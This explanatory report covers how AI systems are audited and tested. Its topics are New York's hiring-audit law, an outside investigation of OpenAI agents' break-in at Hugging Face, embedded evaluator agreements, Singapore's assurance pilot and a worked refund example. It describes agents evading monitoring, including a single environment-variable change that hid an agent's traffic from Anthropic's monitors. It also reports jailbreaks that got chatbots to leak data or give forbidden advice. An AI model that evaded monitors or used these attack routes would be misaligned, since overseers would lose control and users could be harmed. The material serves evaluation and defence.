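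Local Law 144 requires the auditor to be independent, with no financial stake in the employer or the outcome, although the employer hires the auditor. The audit reports impact ratios, which divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a convention in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate further. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require employers to act if an audit finds a disparity, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out.

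*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested whether the law was working. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a motivated job seeker might. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask what the students had missed.

| | Employers | Published an audit | Published a notice |
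| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents, but Wright and colleagues could not say how many of the others were breaking the law. The law covers only tools that replace human judgement or weigh heavily in it, and each employer decides whether its own tool does, so two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' letters, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that when an employer publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it is breaking the law.

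The published audits were suspiciously favorable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In a companion study, people at audit firms said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, break the four-fifths rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Suppose 100 tools pass and 100 fail, and employers publish half of the passing audits but only one in twenty of the failing ones. A reader would find 50 passing audits and five failing ones, and would conclude that one tool in eleven fails when half do.

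Employers had a financial reason not to publish audits. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year, while a discrimination case can cost far more, and a published audit could become evidence in one. Employers were also unlikely to be fined, because enforcement relied on complaints and candidates can't complain about a tool they don't know about. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaint when they published their paper.

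The law also makes employers responsible for the audit, although most lease their tools. Neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's training data or the system's workings. The city's rules also leave much of the audit method open. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that an employer may exclude some of its past data, such as data from a particular period, as long as it discloses the exclusion.

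The study covered only the first few months of enforcement and only employers that recruit from one university, mostly for professional jobs. A later audit suggests that the problem persisted. The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the city had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). They made 13 recommendations. The comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", partly because of how the city handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

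The law failed mainly in who decided whether an audit was required, who decided whether to publish it, and what happened after a bad result. The evidence above does not show that the auditors miscalculated. A firm buying a hiring tool should therefore ask the vendor for every audit of it, including any that customers chose not to publish.

### The Hugging Face investigation

A developer can limit an investigation even when it invites one. Three researchers from the evaluation non-profit METR and from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. No law required an outside investigation. Goyal and colleagues note that the incident did not even trigger mandatory reporting in California, where the rules cover a narrow class of critical incidents.

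The researchers planned two days on site but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to further visits after early versions of their report left questions open. They had to keep to seven agreed questions, could not query the main model, and had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable, as Charnock and colleagues report. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published report.

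The researchers at OpenAI had to infer from records why the main model acted as it did, because they couldn't replay its actions under changed conditions, which the UK's AI Security Institute did with Mythos 5. A customer of OpenAI could learn from their report how the agents behaved in one incident, but not whether a repaired system would behave better.

### Promises of employee-like access

In September 2026, leaders of several AI companies promised outside evaluators much more access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators, with desks in its offices, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk assessment teams. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support.

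The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, followed on 18 September. It sets five conditions:

- Evaluators control their own reports, and have no owner, significant business or result-dependent payment that ties them to an AI developer.
- Developers host several organisations with different expertise, which may say where they disagree.
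- Evaluators disclose their methods, access and terms, and can speak directly to the developer's board. The developer may redact only to protect critical interests, such as security and customers' data, and must finish doing so within a set time.
- Developers don't retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that would survive such findings.
- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

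Some signatories lead organisations, including Transluce, that hope to do this work, so they stand to benefit if there is more of it. The conditions would restrict them as well as the developers.

The detailed designs differ in how they choose what to examine. Charnock and colleagues start with areas of risk. They want evaluators to be present continuously and to examine how a developer monitors its AI agents, what it permits them to do, and whether its models are aligned. The evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every three months. A named senior employee would be responsible for the developer's response, and the developer would publish which recommendations it planned to adopt.

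Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators start with the developer's own safety claims and try to verify or refute them. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims a developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developer uses to align and control it. The claims are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests did not bring it out, that it never happened during internal use, and that monitors would detect reasoning about it. This approach gives readers a clear verdict on each claim, but it could miss a fault that no claim covers and that evaluators with a wider brief might find.

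### Capture, and why evaluators want to be inside

Evaluators who work in a developer's office for years may befriend its staff or hope for a job there. They could come to see the developer's problems as its staff do, which critics of regulators call capture. Charnock and colleagues accept that long-term proximity creates this risk. Where rotation isn't practical, they suggest that the evaluators' colleagues who work elsewhere periodically review the embedded team's findings.

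Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders can't find some problems at all. Its example is the Hugging Face incident, which tests of a finished model could not have caught because it arose much earlier in development.

METR's first pilot is better evidence because it uncovered a flaw. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to evade part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. Changing a single setting (an environment variable) made the system label an agent's traffic as coming from somewhere else, so the traffic largely escaped monitoring. METR said the flaw would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. Someone with only a customer's account could not have found it through queries, however many they ran.

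Other industries accept the risk that inspectors will grow too close to the companies they inspect, in exchange for more thorough inspections. The American nuclear regulator, for example, stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant. But those inspectors work for a government that can compel access, while evaluators embedded at AI companies need the company's permission. So far there have been too few embedded assessments to tell whether this dependence makes evaluators' reports less critical.

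### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, METR, Transluce, Apollo and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI's protocols cover scope, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, waiting periods and publication. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the description of each task.

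| Assessor | What it examines | Known terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
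| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; several models, at least one of them internal-only |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its contract in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. OpenAI approves each staff member who takes part and decides on each request for more access, but Transluce will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI declined. OpenAI can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models. Transluce will give an unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

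Under an unusual rule in its terms with OpenAI, Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This would apply, for example, if an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been switched off for a week. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how this limited its conclusions, so readers would know that something was missing but not what it was. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

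These terms meet the forum's conditions fairly well on editorial control and access to the board. They do worse on redaction, because "non-public information" covers much more than critical interests. They also fall short on access, since Transluce says its access will not be comparable to an employee's.

Critics make the same point about the whole programme. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could deter the employees with the most to report. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation,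 that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they don't fulfil Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down. Buyers should probably treat Goodfire's findings as expert help to OpenAI rather than as an independent check.

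Buyers may also have to wait to learn about flaws. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. The delay keeps attackers from exploiting a flaw, but customers go on using the flawed system in the meantime. The insurer could ask its supplier to tell customers privately when a delayed finding affects a model they use.

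### Whether companies act on what auditors find

The best available count is in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026. It covers 1,120 findings from 449 outside evaluations of frontier models between March 2023 and August 2026. Of these, 211 were adverse findings that pointed to a credible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer, judged by developers' own published safety frameworks. The researchers classed 179 of the 211 as significant risks. For 154 of those (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

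The study counted a response only if the company publicly documented a particular remedy, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, and explicitly linked it to the finding. A company that quietly fixed a fault would count as not having responded, so the share of findings that companies ignored could be much lower than 86%. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the study, also co-wrote the GovAI proposal and signed the forum's letter, so he had already argued for stronger outside oversight.

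Companies say that outside testing changes their systems. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits work by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute with "concrete improvements". That phrase is too vague for a buyer to check. A supplier that has fixed a fault can usually name the fault and the version that fixed it without revealing how the fix works. Until it does, the insurer should assume the fault is still there.

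In one recent case, an external finding seems more likely to have changed a decision. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reported that agents could evade OpenAI's monitoring in several ways, and that the company was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The timing suggests that the testing contributed to this change, but OpenAI may already have planned it.

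An outside review can also agree with a company's conclusion but undermine its argument. In its October *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

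METR also saw examples that the public version left out, which led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A buyer who read only METR's verdict, "low risk", would miss that it rests on the limits of the models available in July. The verdict is much weaker evidence that a stronger model released in November is low risk, even if the safeguards haven't changed.

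### Reading an audit report, and keeping score

Before the insurer gives weight to an audit report, it should look for answers to these questions:

- Who paid the auditor, and does the auditor have other business with the supplier?
- Who wrote the questions, and what access did the supplier refuse?
- Could the supplier redact the report or stop its publication, and does the auditor say whether redactions affect the conclusions?
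- Do the conclusions depend on the model's good behaviour, on safeguards, or on the model being too weak to do harm?
- What did the supplier do about each serious finding, and did anyone outside the company test the repair?

A report that answers none of these questions may still be accurate, but the insurer has no way to tell. An auditor can give good answers without being perfectly independent. Transluce's contract, for example, has real restrictions, but a reader who knows about them can adjust for them.

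To show that audits change decisions, developers would have to record their plans before the auditors report. A developer would file its planned release date, safeguards and permissions with its board or a regulator. After the audit, it would publish each serious finding, what it changed in response, and the result of the auditor's retest. If developers delayed or altered releases much more often after serious findings than after clean audits, the findings would probably be the reason. If plans hardly ever changed, the audits would be serving mainly as publicity.

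That comparison could still mislead, because a developer that knows about a fault may be planning a delay anyway. In a stricter trial, researchers would randomly choose which of several similar releases the auditors examine first, and a second team would examine all of them six months later. If the releases audited first had no fewer serious faults than the others, the first audits would have achieved little.

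The insurer can keep a simpler record of its own. Before opening an audit report, the person responsible writes down whether the insurer would adopt the model and with what restrictions. After reading it, they note what they changed and which finding led to each change. If the insurer reads a dozen reports, several with serious findings, and never changes a decision, the audits are not affecting which models it buys or how it uses them.

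## How a firm can combine its own tests with external review

The insurer will get more from an audit report if it first decides what it needs outsiders to find out. It can list every claim that its planned use depends on, then assign each one to whoever is most likely to find out if it is false. This procedure combines the three positions: external audits cover what customers can't see, the insurer's own tests cover its task and application, and restrictions cover what nobody can check.

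| Claim | Who should check it | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's general abilities, including dangerous ones | External evaluators | They have unpublished tests and the computing power to run them |
| How well the model's safeguards resist attack | External evaluators | Attacking a model takes specialist skill, and some attacks require the weights |
| How the supplier trains, tests and releases models | External auditors with access to the supplier | Customers can't read the records or interview the staff |
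| How often the model gets the firm's task wrong | The adopter | It has real cases and knows the right answers |
| Whether the model works for local customers, in their languages | The adopter | Outsiders seldom have the data |
| Whether the whole application keeps to its permissions | The adopter, with outside testers to attack it | Only the adopter can open up the application, but its builders tend to try the attacks they planned for |
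| That the model has no backdoor and never misbehaves | Nobody; the adopter limits what the model can do | No amount of testing can prove it |

Resaro's *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant*, a testing firm's account of its own work, reports that the same language model could pass or fail tests for invented facts depending on the system around it. A firm that adopts the model therefore still has to test its own application.

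Outsiders are most useful for thinking of problems that the firm has missed. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes between searching for known kinds of harm, which automated tools do well, and discovering new kinds. For discovery, it recommends lasting involvement by people outside the development team. The insurer's staff can check thousands of letters for misread dates, but someone who has never worked in claims may be more likely to ask what happens when a letter contains instructions hidden in white text.

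The insurer may have to hire these people. *FLARE-AI* (2026) distinguishes contracted testers from independent researchers, who have no conflict of interest and can respond quickly to new problems. The insurer can protect a contracted tester's independence by having its review staff, not the project team, choose the tester and write the questions.

### Singapore's assurance pilot

The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot from February to May 2025. According to the foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), the pilot paired 17 organisations that had generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. They came from Singapore and eight other jurisdictions. Sixteen of the applications were already in use, although seven of those were in beta or open only to a limited group.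 The rules required an outside party to test the whole application, not just the underlying model.

Most of the organisations wanted to know whether their application was accurate and robust. The next most common concerns were compliance with industry rules and unsafe content. Testers rarely used standard benchmarks except for unsafe content, because no benchmark covers a bank's internal policies or an airport's shops. They mostly wrote test cases for the particular application, and many added attacks or simulations of unusual users.

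At Changi General Hospital, the application summarised medical reports and recommended follow-up care. The tester, SoftServe, first compared the final output with what a medical expert considered correct. It then added two checks inside the application. One compared the facts the model had extracted with the correct facts, and the other ran the extracted facts through the decision tree in the medical guideline to find the recommendation that should follow. These checks can show which step went wrong, and SoftServe could run them with ordinary code. The foundation warns against relying on average scores, because a summary of a colonoscopy report that gets only the number of polyps wrong may score well and still be useless.

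The AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) describes how two outside testers examined Changi Airport's chatbot. PRISM Eval attacked the chatbot to make it produce unsafe content. Guardrails AI invented passengers with unusual needs and generated large numbers of questions based on them, looking for false answers, toxic content and needless refusals. An attacker would have no reason to report a needless refusal, because to the attacker it is a successful defence.

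Thirteen of the 17 participants had trouble finding or creating suitable test data. Five had problems with confidentiality or security, and four couldn't see enough of what happened inside the application. Many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks. Most testers used only a few hundred cases. By the rule of three, even if 300 cases produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%.

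Adopters should check outside testers' statistics too. A tester needs about 92,000 prompts to have a 99.99% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in 10,000 prompts. In a guest article in the foundation's report, a co-founder of Guardrails AI writes that about 10,000 prompts are enough for that level of confidence, but they would catch the failure only about 63% of the time.

The organisers' report is a good guide to how firms test and the obstacles they face. But the organisers chose not to see the test results, so the report can't show how many faults the outsiders found or how many of those the firms had missed.

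### What the successor programme has found

A permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened on 7 July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). The AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* reports 30 applications from 14 sectors. That total seems to include the pilot, because the foundation's *Case Study Compendium* lists 17 cases from 2025 and 13 from 2026. Some of the new case studies describe what the testers found.

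The most useful example for an adopter is the AI Verify Foundation's *CityInsights*, which describes a chatbot that gives managers at the property company City Developments information on sales, leases and finances. Each manager may see only some of this data. An outside firm, Knovel Engineering, tested seven user accounts against four areas of data. The chatbot blocked direct requests for forbidden data. It also refused an indirect request at the start of a conversation, but complied with the same request after several legitimate questions. Knovel would have missed this fault if it had tested only indirect requests or only multi-turn conversations.

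City Developments fixed the fault, and Knovel confirmed that the fix worked. But the chatbot, which had previously explained how it reached its answers, now refused to do so. Knovel noticed only because it reran its earlier tests as well as the failed ones. The work took City Developments about 50 hours and Knovel about 240.

The AI Verify Foundation's *Jingjai* covers an assistant that tells employees of a Thai bank's technology company about their insurance and benefits. The tester, Vulcan, ran 1,276 attacks in English, Thai, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters. Attacks succeeded slightly more often in Thai than in English. Vulcan got the assistant to name shares to buy, which it was not supposed to do, by asking in Thai for a fortune-cookie message. Attacks succeeded less often in romanised Thai, but only because the assistant didn't fully understand it. Since a model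 can resist attacks simply by failing to understand them, a firm should check in each language that the model can do its ordinary job.

In the AI Verify Foundation's *AGILTrust*, the tester AIDX could see only the outputs of a tool that analyses news for misinformation. When the tool refused or returned a blank, AIDX couldn't always tell whether the model, the application or a safety filter was the cause. AIDX spent 29 days on the exercise, and the tool's owner, ST Engineering, spent 18. ST Engineering used much of that time to define what a bad analysis looked like and configure the filters, so a firm that hires a tester still has to decide what counts as failure.

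Because the participants volunteered and the testers sell their services, these cases can't show how often outside review finds serious problems. Buyers also need a way to judge the testers. In May 2026 Singapore announced a programme to accredit them, which the foundation calls the first of its kind in Asia.

### Why two reviews should miss different faults

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the insurer's internal review misses 30% of serious faults and an external review misses 40%. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of the faults. If the external reviewers miss every fault that the insurer missed, both miss 30%, and the external review has added nothing. In general,

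share missed by both = m × q

where m is the share of faults that the internal review misses and q is the share of those that the external review misses too.

The insurer should therefore care more about q than about an outside tester's overall miss rate. A tester that misses 60% of all faults, but only half of those the insurer missed, would be a better choice than one that misses 40% of all faults but 70% of those the insurer missed. The first would leave 15% of all faults undetected, and the second would leave 21%.

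A firm can roughly estimate how many faults both teams missed by comparing their findings. Suppose an insurer's internal reviewers find 12 serious faults, the external reviewers find ten, and six are on both lists. The external reviewers found half of the internal team's 12. If they also found half of all the faults, there are about 20. The two lists contain 16 different faults, so about four remain undiscovered. This estimate will be too low if both teams tend to overlook the same things. For a more direct measure, the insurer can plant a few known faults in a test copy of the model and count how many each team misses.

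Good comparisons of internal and external findings on the same system are scarce. METR's work at Anthropic comes close. METR found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to Charnock and colleagues, but the work doesn't show which of the Anthropic staff's findings METR would have missed.

There is better evidence on how much testing methods overlap. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) applied different evaluators to the same 2,160 runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks. The benchmark's own scoring and a language model acting as judge gave the same verdict on 56.2% of runs. When the judge assessed the same run twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. A firm would therefore find many more disagreements by adding a different method than by rerunning the same judge, which would add almost nothing. Someone would still have to work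 out which verdict was right when the methods disagreed.

Two reviews can also share a bias if both use the same AI judge. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found that the choice of judge changed how safe medical models appeared. Judges rated models from their own provider differently from other models, even after adjustment for each judge's overall strictness. In the Singapore pilot's report, a PwC partner writes that PwC hadn't seen this bias in its own assessments. A firm can easily avoid the risk by using judges from different companies and having people check a sample.

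Outside testers can also work without seeing the firm's test list for the first half of their time, so that the list doesn't steer them towards the same faults. The firm should then give them the design documents. In Singapore, the testing firm Advai improved its attacks on a fact-checking service once it knew how each step passed work to the next.

Two teams can get very different results even when their work is equally good. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when attack success rates from different tests can be compared. Suppose an attack works 2% of the time, and one team tries it once while another tries it ten times and counts any success. Their expected success rates would be 2% and about 18% for the same weakness. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a team's make-up, instructions and available tools can also change what it finds. The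 insurer should ask both teams to agree before testing on what counts as one attack and one success.

### A worked example: refunds

An online retailer wants an open-weight model to answer customers and issue refunds. Each month it gets 4,000 refund requests for items under £50. Staff pay about 3,000 of them, at an average of £30, and rightly refuse the rest. All the figures in this example are invented.

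The retailer first sets the system's risk tier. Drafting replies for staff would be low risk, answering customers directly would be medium risk, and moving money would be high risk. The British government's guidance in CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025) also has teams choose tests by type of system, use and level of risk. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* advises evaluators to adjust the amount of testing and the pass marks to the risks.

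The retailer then reduces the risk before testing anything. Ordinary code, which the model can't change, pays refunds only to the card used to buy the item. It allows one refund per item, caps each at £50 and stops all payments once they reach £4,500 in a day, compared with about £3,000 on a normal day. These limits would hold even if the model had a backdoor.

For general ability and safeguards, the retailer uses outside evidence. It shortlists two models whose weights an independent body has tested. It reads in the body's report how easily planted instructions hijacked each model, and checks that the hashes of its downloaded files match those in the report. No outsider has tested the retailer's own application, so the retailer hires a testing firm for three weeks. The review staff ask the testers to try to obtain refunds they aren't owed, see other customers' orders, and get the model to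 make promises the retailer would have to honour.

Meanwhile the retailer runs its own tests. The review staff write down the pass marks before testing starts, because a team that is eager to launch and has already counted seven errors will argue that seven is acceptable.

| Failure | Test | Pass mark | Highest plausible failure rate at the pass mark (95% bound) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pays a refund that isn't due | 1,000 past requests that staff rightly refused | At most 4 failures | 0.9% |
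| Refuses a refund that is due | 1,000 past requests that staff rightly paid | At most 20 failures | 2.9% |
| Reveals another customer's data | 600 attacks written by staff | No failures | 0.5%, for attacks like these |

The retailer bases the marks on how much harm each mistake would do. If the model paid 1% of the 1,000 requests it should refuse, the retailer would wrongly pay at most ten refunds a month, or £500. It can tolerate more wrongful refusals because the customer can ask for a person. Staff count payments by checking the payment records in the test system instead of asking another model to judge the conversation.

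In the first run, the model pays seven refunds that aren't due, so it fails. Five of the seven involve orders that arrived in two parcels. The retailer sends all such orders to staff and tests the model on 1,000 new requests that don't involve them. The model makes two errors and passes. Staff find no data leaks, but the outside testers get the model to confirm another customer's address after some friendly questions about delivery times. The retailer's code had checked who owned an order before paying a refund, but not before looking up the order. The retailer adds the check, the testers try again, and the retailer reruns all its own tests.

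The head of review, who has the authority to stop the launch, then signs a short record of the decision. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer with a commercial interest in such records, proposed a list of contents to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The record would describe the system and its permitted use, the evidence, the findings and their limits, and the remaining risks. It would also state who is responsible, the conditions of approval, and which events require a new assessment.

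The retailer first launches the model on 5% of requests. Staff approve every refund for a month, and then the model handles the same share without approval. That share is 200 requests a month, of which about 50 should be refused, far too few to confirm an error rate below 1%. The retailer can still learn whether customers send kinds of request that its tests left out. If nothing surprising happens, it raises the share to a quarter and then to all requests.

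Singapore's government and Google took a similarly gradual approach to testing agents that operate a computer. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents*, they spent about four months on three uses with different levels of risk. Rajah & Tann Asia's *AI Agents Sandbox* reports that the results were promising for automation but also showed risks in oversight, cyber-security and privacy.

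Customers who get a refund they weren't owed rarely complain, so the retailer can't rely on complaints to find these errors. Each month, staff check a random sample of 300 refunds that the model paid. At the highest error rate the retailer accepts, the sample would contain about one wrong refund on average, and four or more only about 2% of the time. The retailer therefore stops automatic refunds if staff find four or more. Staff also check a sample of refusals, since some customers give up without asking for a person. Many firms skip this work. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites a finding that fewer than half of organisations, and only 9% of small firms, actively monitor the AI they use for accuracy, drift and misuse.

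The retailer tests any new version of the model and any new instructions. It also tests again before it raises the £50 cap, changes its returns policy, gives the model a new tool or starts selling in another language, and after an outsider publishes a serious finding about the model. For a new language or tool, it brings back the outside testers because its old test cases give little evidence of how the model will handle either.

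The retailer also sets rules for switching off automatic refunds. The manager on duty can do this without asking the project team, and must do it if the model reveals a customer's data, if payments hit the daily limit two days in a row, or if the monthly sample contains four wrong refunds. Staff then handle the requests, so the retailer keeps enough trained people for this and practises the switch once a quarter. It turns automatic refunds back on only after someone has found the cause and the repaired system has passed tests on new cases.

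### Contract terms

The retailer controls its own copy of the model. A firm that uses a hosted model or buys a finished product has to get some of that control through the contract. These terms matter most:

- Audit rights let the firm and any outside tester it hires test the service heavily, including by attacking it, and read the supplier's external audit reports with a list of what the supplier removed. The parties should agree on the volume of queries first. In the pilot case AI Verify Foundation's *Vulcan x High Tech Manufacturing Firm* (2025), nobody had anticipated how heavy testing would affect the system's protection against denial-of-service attacks.
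- Change notices give the firm time, perhaps 60 days, to test any change to the service, including a move to another host.
- Incident reports reach the firm within a few days of any break-in, data leak or serious misbehaviour that affects the version it uses, including flaws that the supplier hasn't yet made public.
- Fixed versions stay available for a stated period, such as a year, and overlap with their replacements.
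- Access to logs lets the firm trace the cause of a failure.

Each contract term needs a remedy, such as the right to end the contract without penalty if the supplier changes the model without notice. Customers can share the cost of using their audit rights. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company notes that the Financial Stability Board's proposed practices for financial firms include pooled audits, in which several customers commission one audit of the same supplier.

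### Firms without bargaining power

A small firm usually has to accept a supplier's standard terms, but it can choose a supplier whose terms include dated model versions and notice of their retirement. If it has the skills to run an open-weight model, it gets a fixed version without negotiating. It can also keep a second model ready to switch to if its supplier changes the service without warning.

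Firms can get some help for free. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* covers five common risks and advises on how much to test and what score is good enough. The AI Verify Foundation introduces firms in the Sandbox to specialist testers and offers limited funding, though taking part doesn't bring regulatory approval. A trade association could commission a shared set of attacks on refund assistants, so each member would need to add only its own policies and cases.

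With about 60 hours, a small shop could have someone who didn't choose the model check 200 real requests, spend a day trying to cheat the assistant, and use the remaining time to set hard limits on payments. If the assistant handled all 200 requests correctly, its error rate would probably be below 1.5%. If that is still too high, or if nobody has time to check a sample every month, the assistant can prepare each refund for a person to approve.
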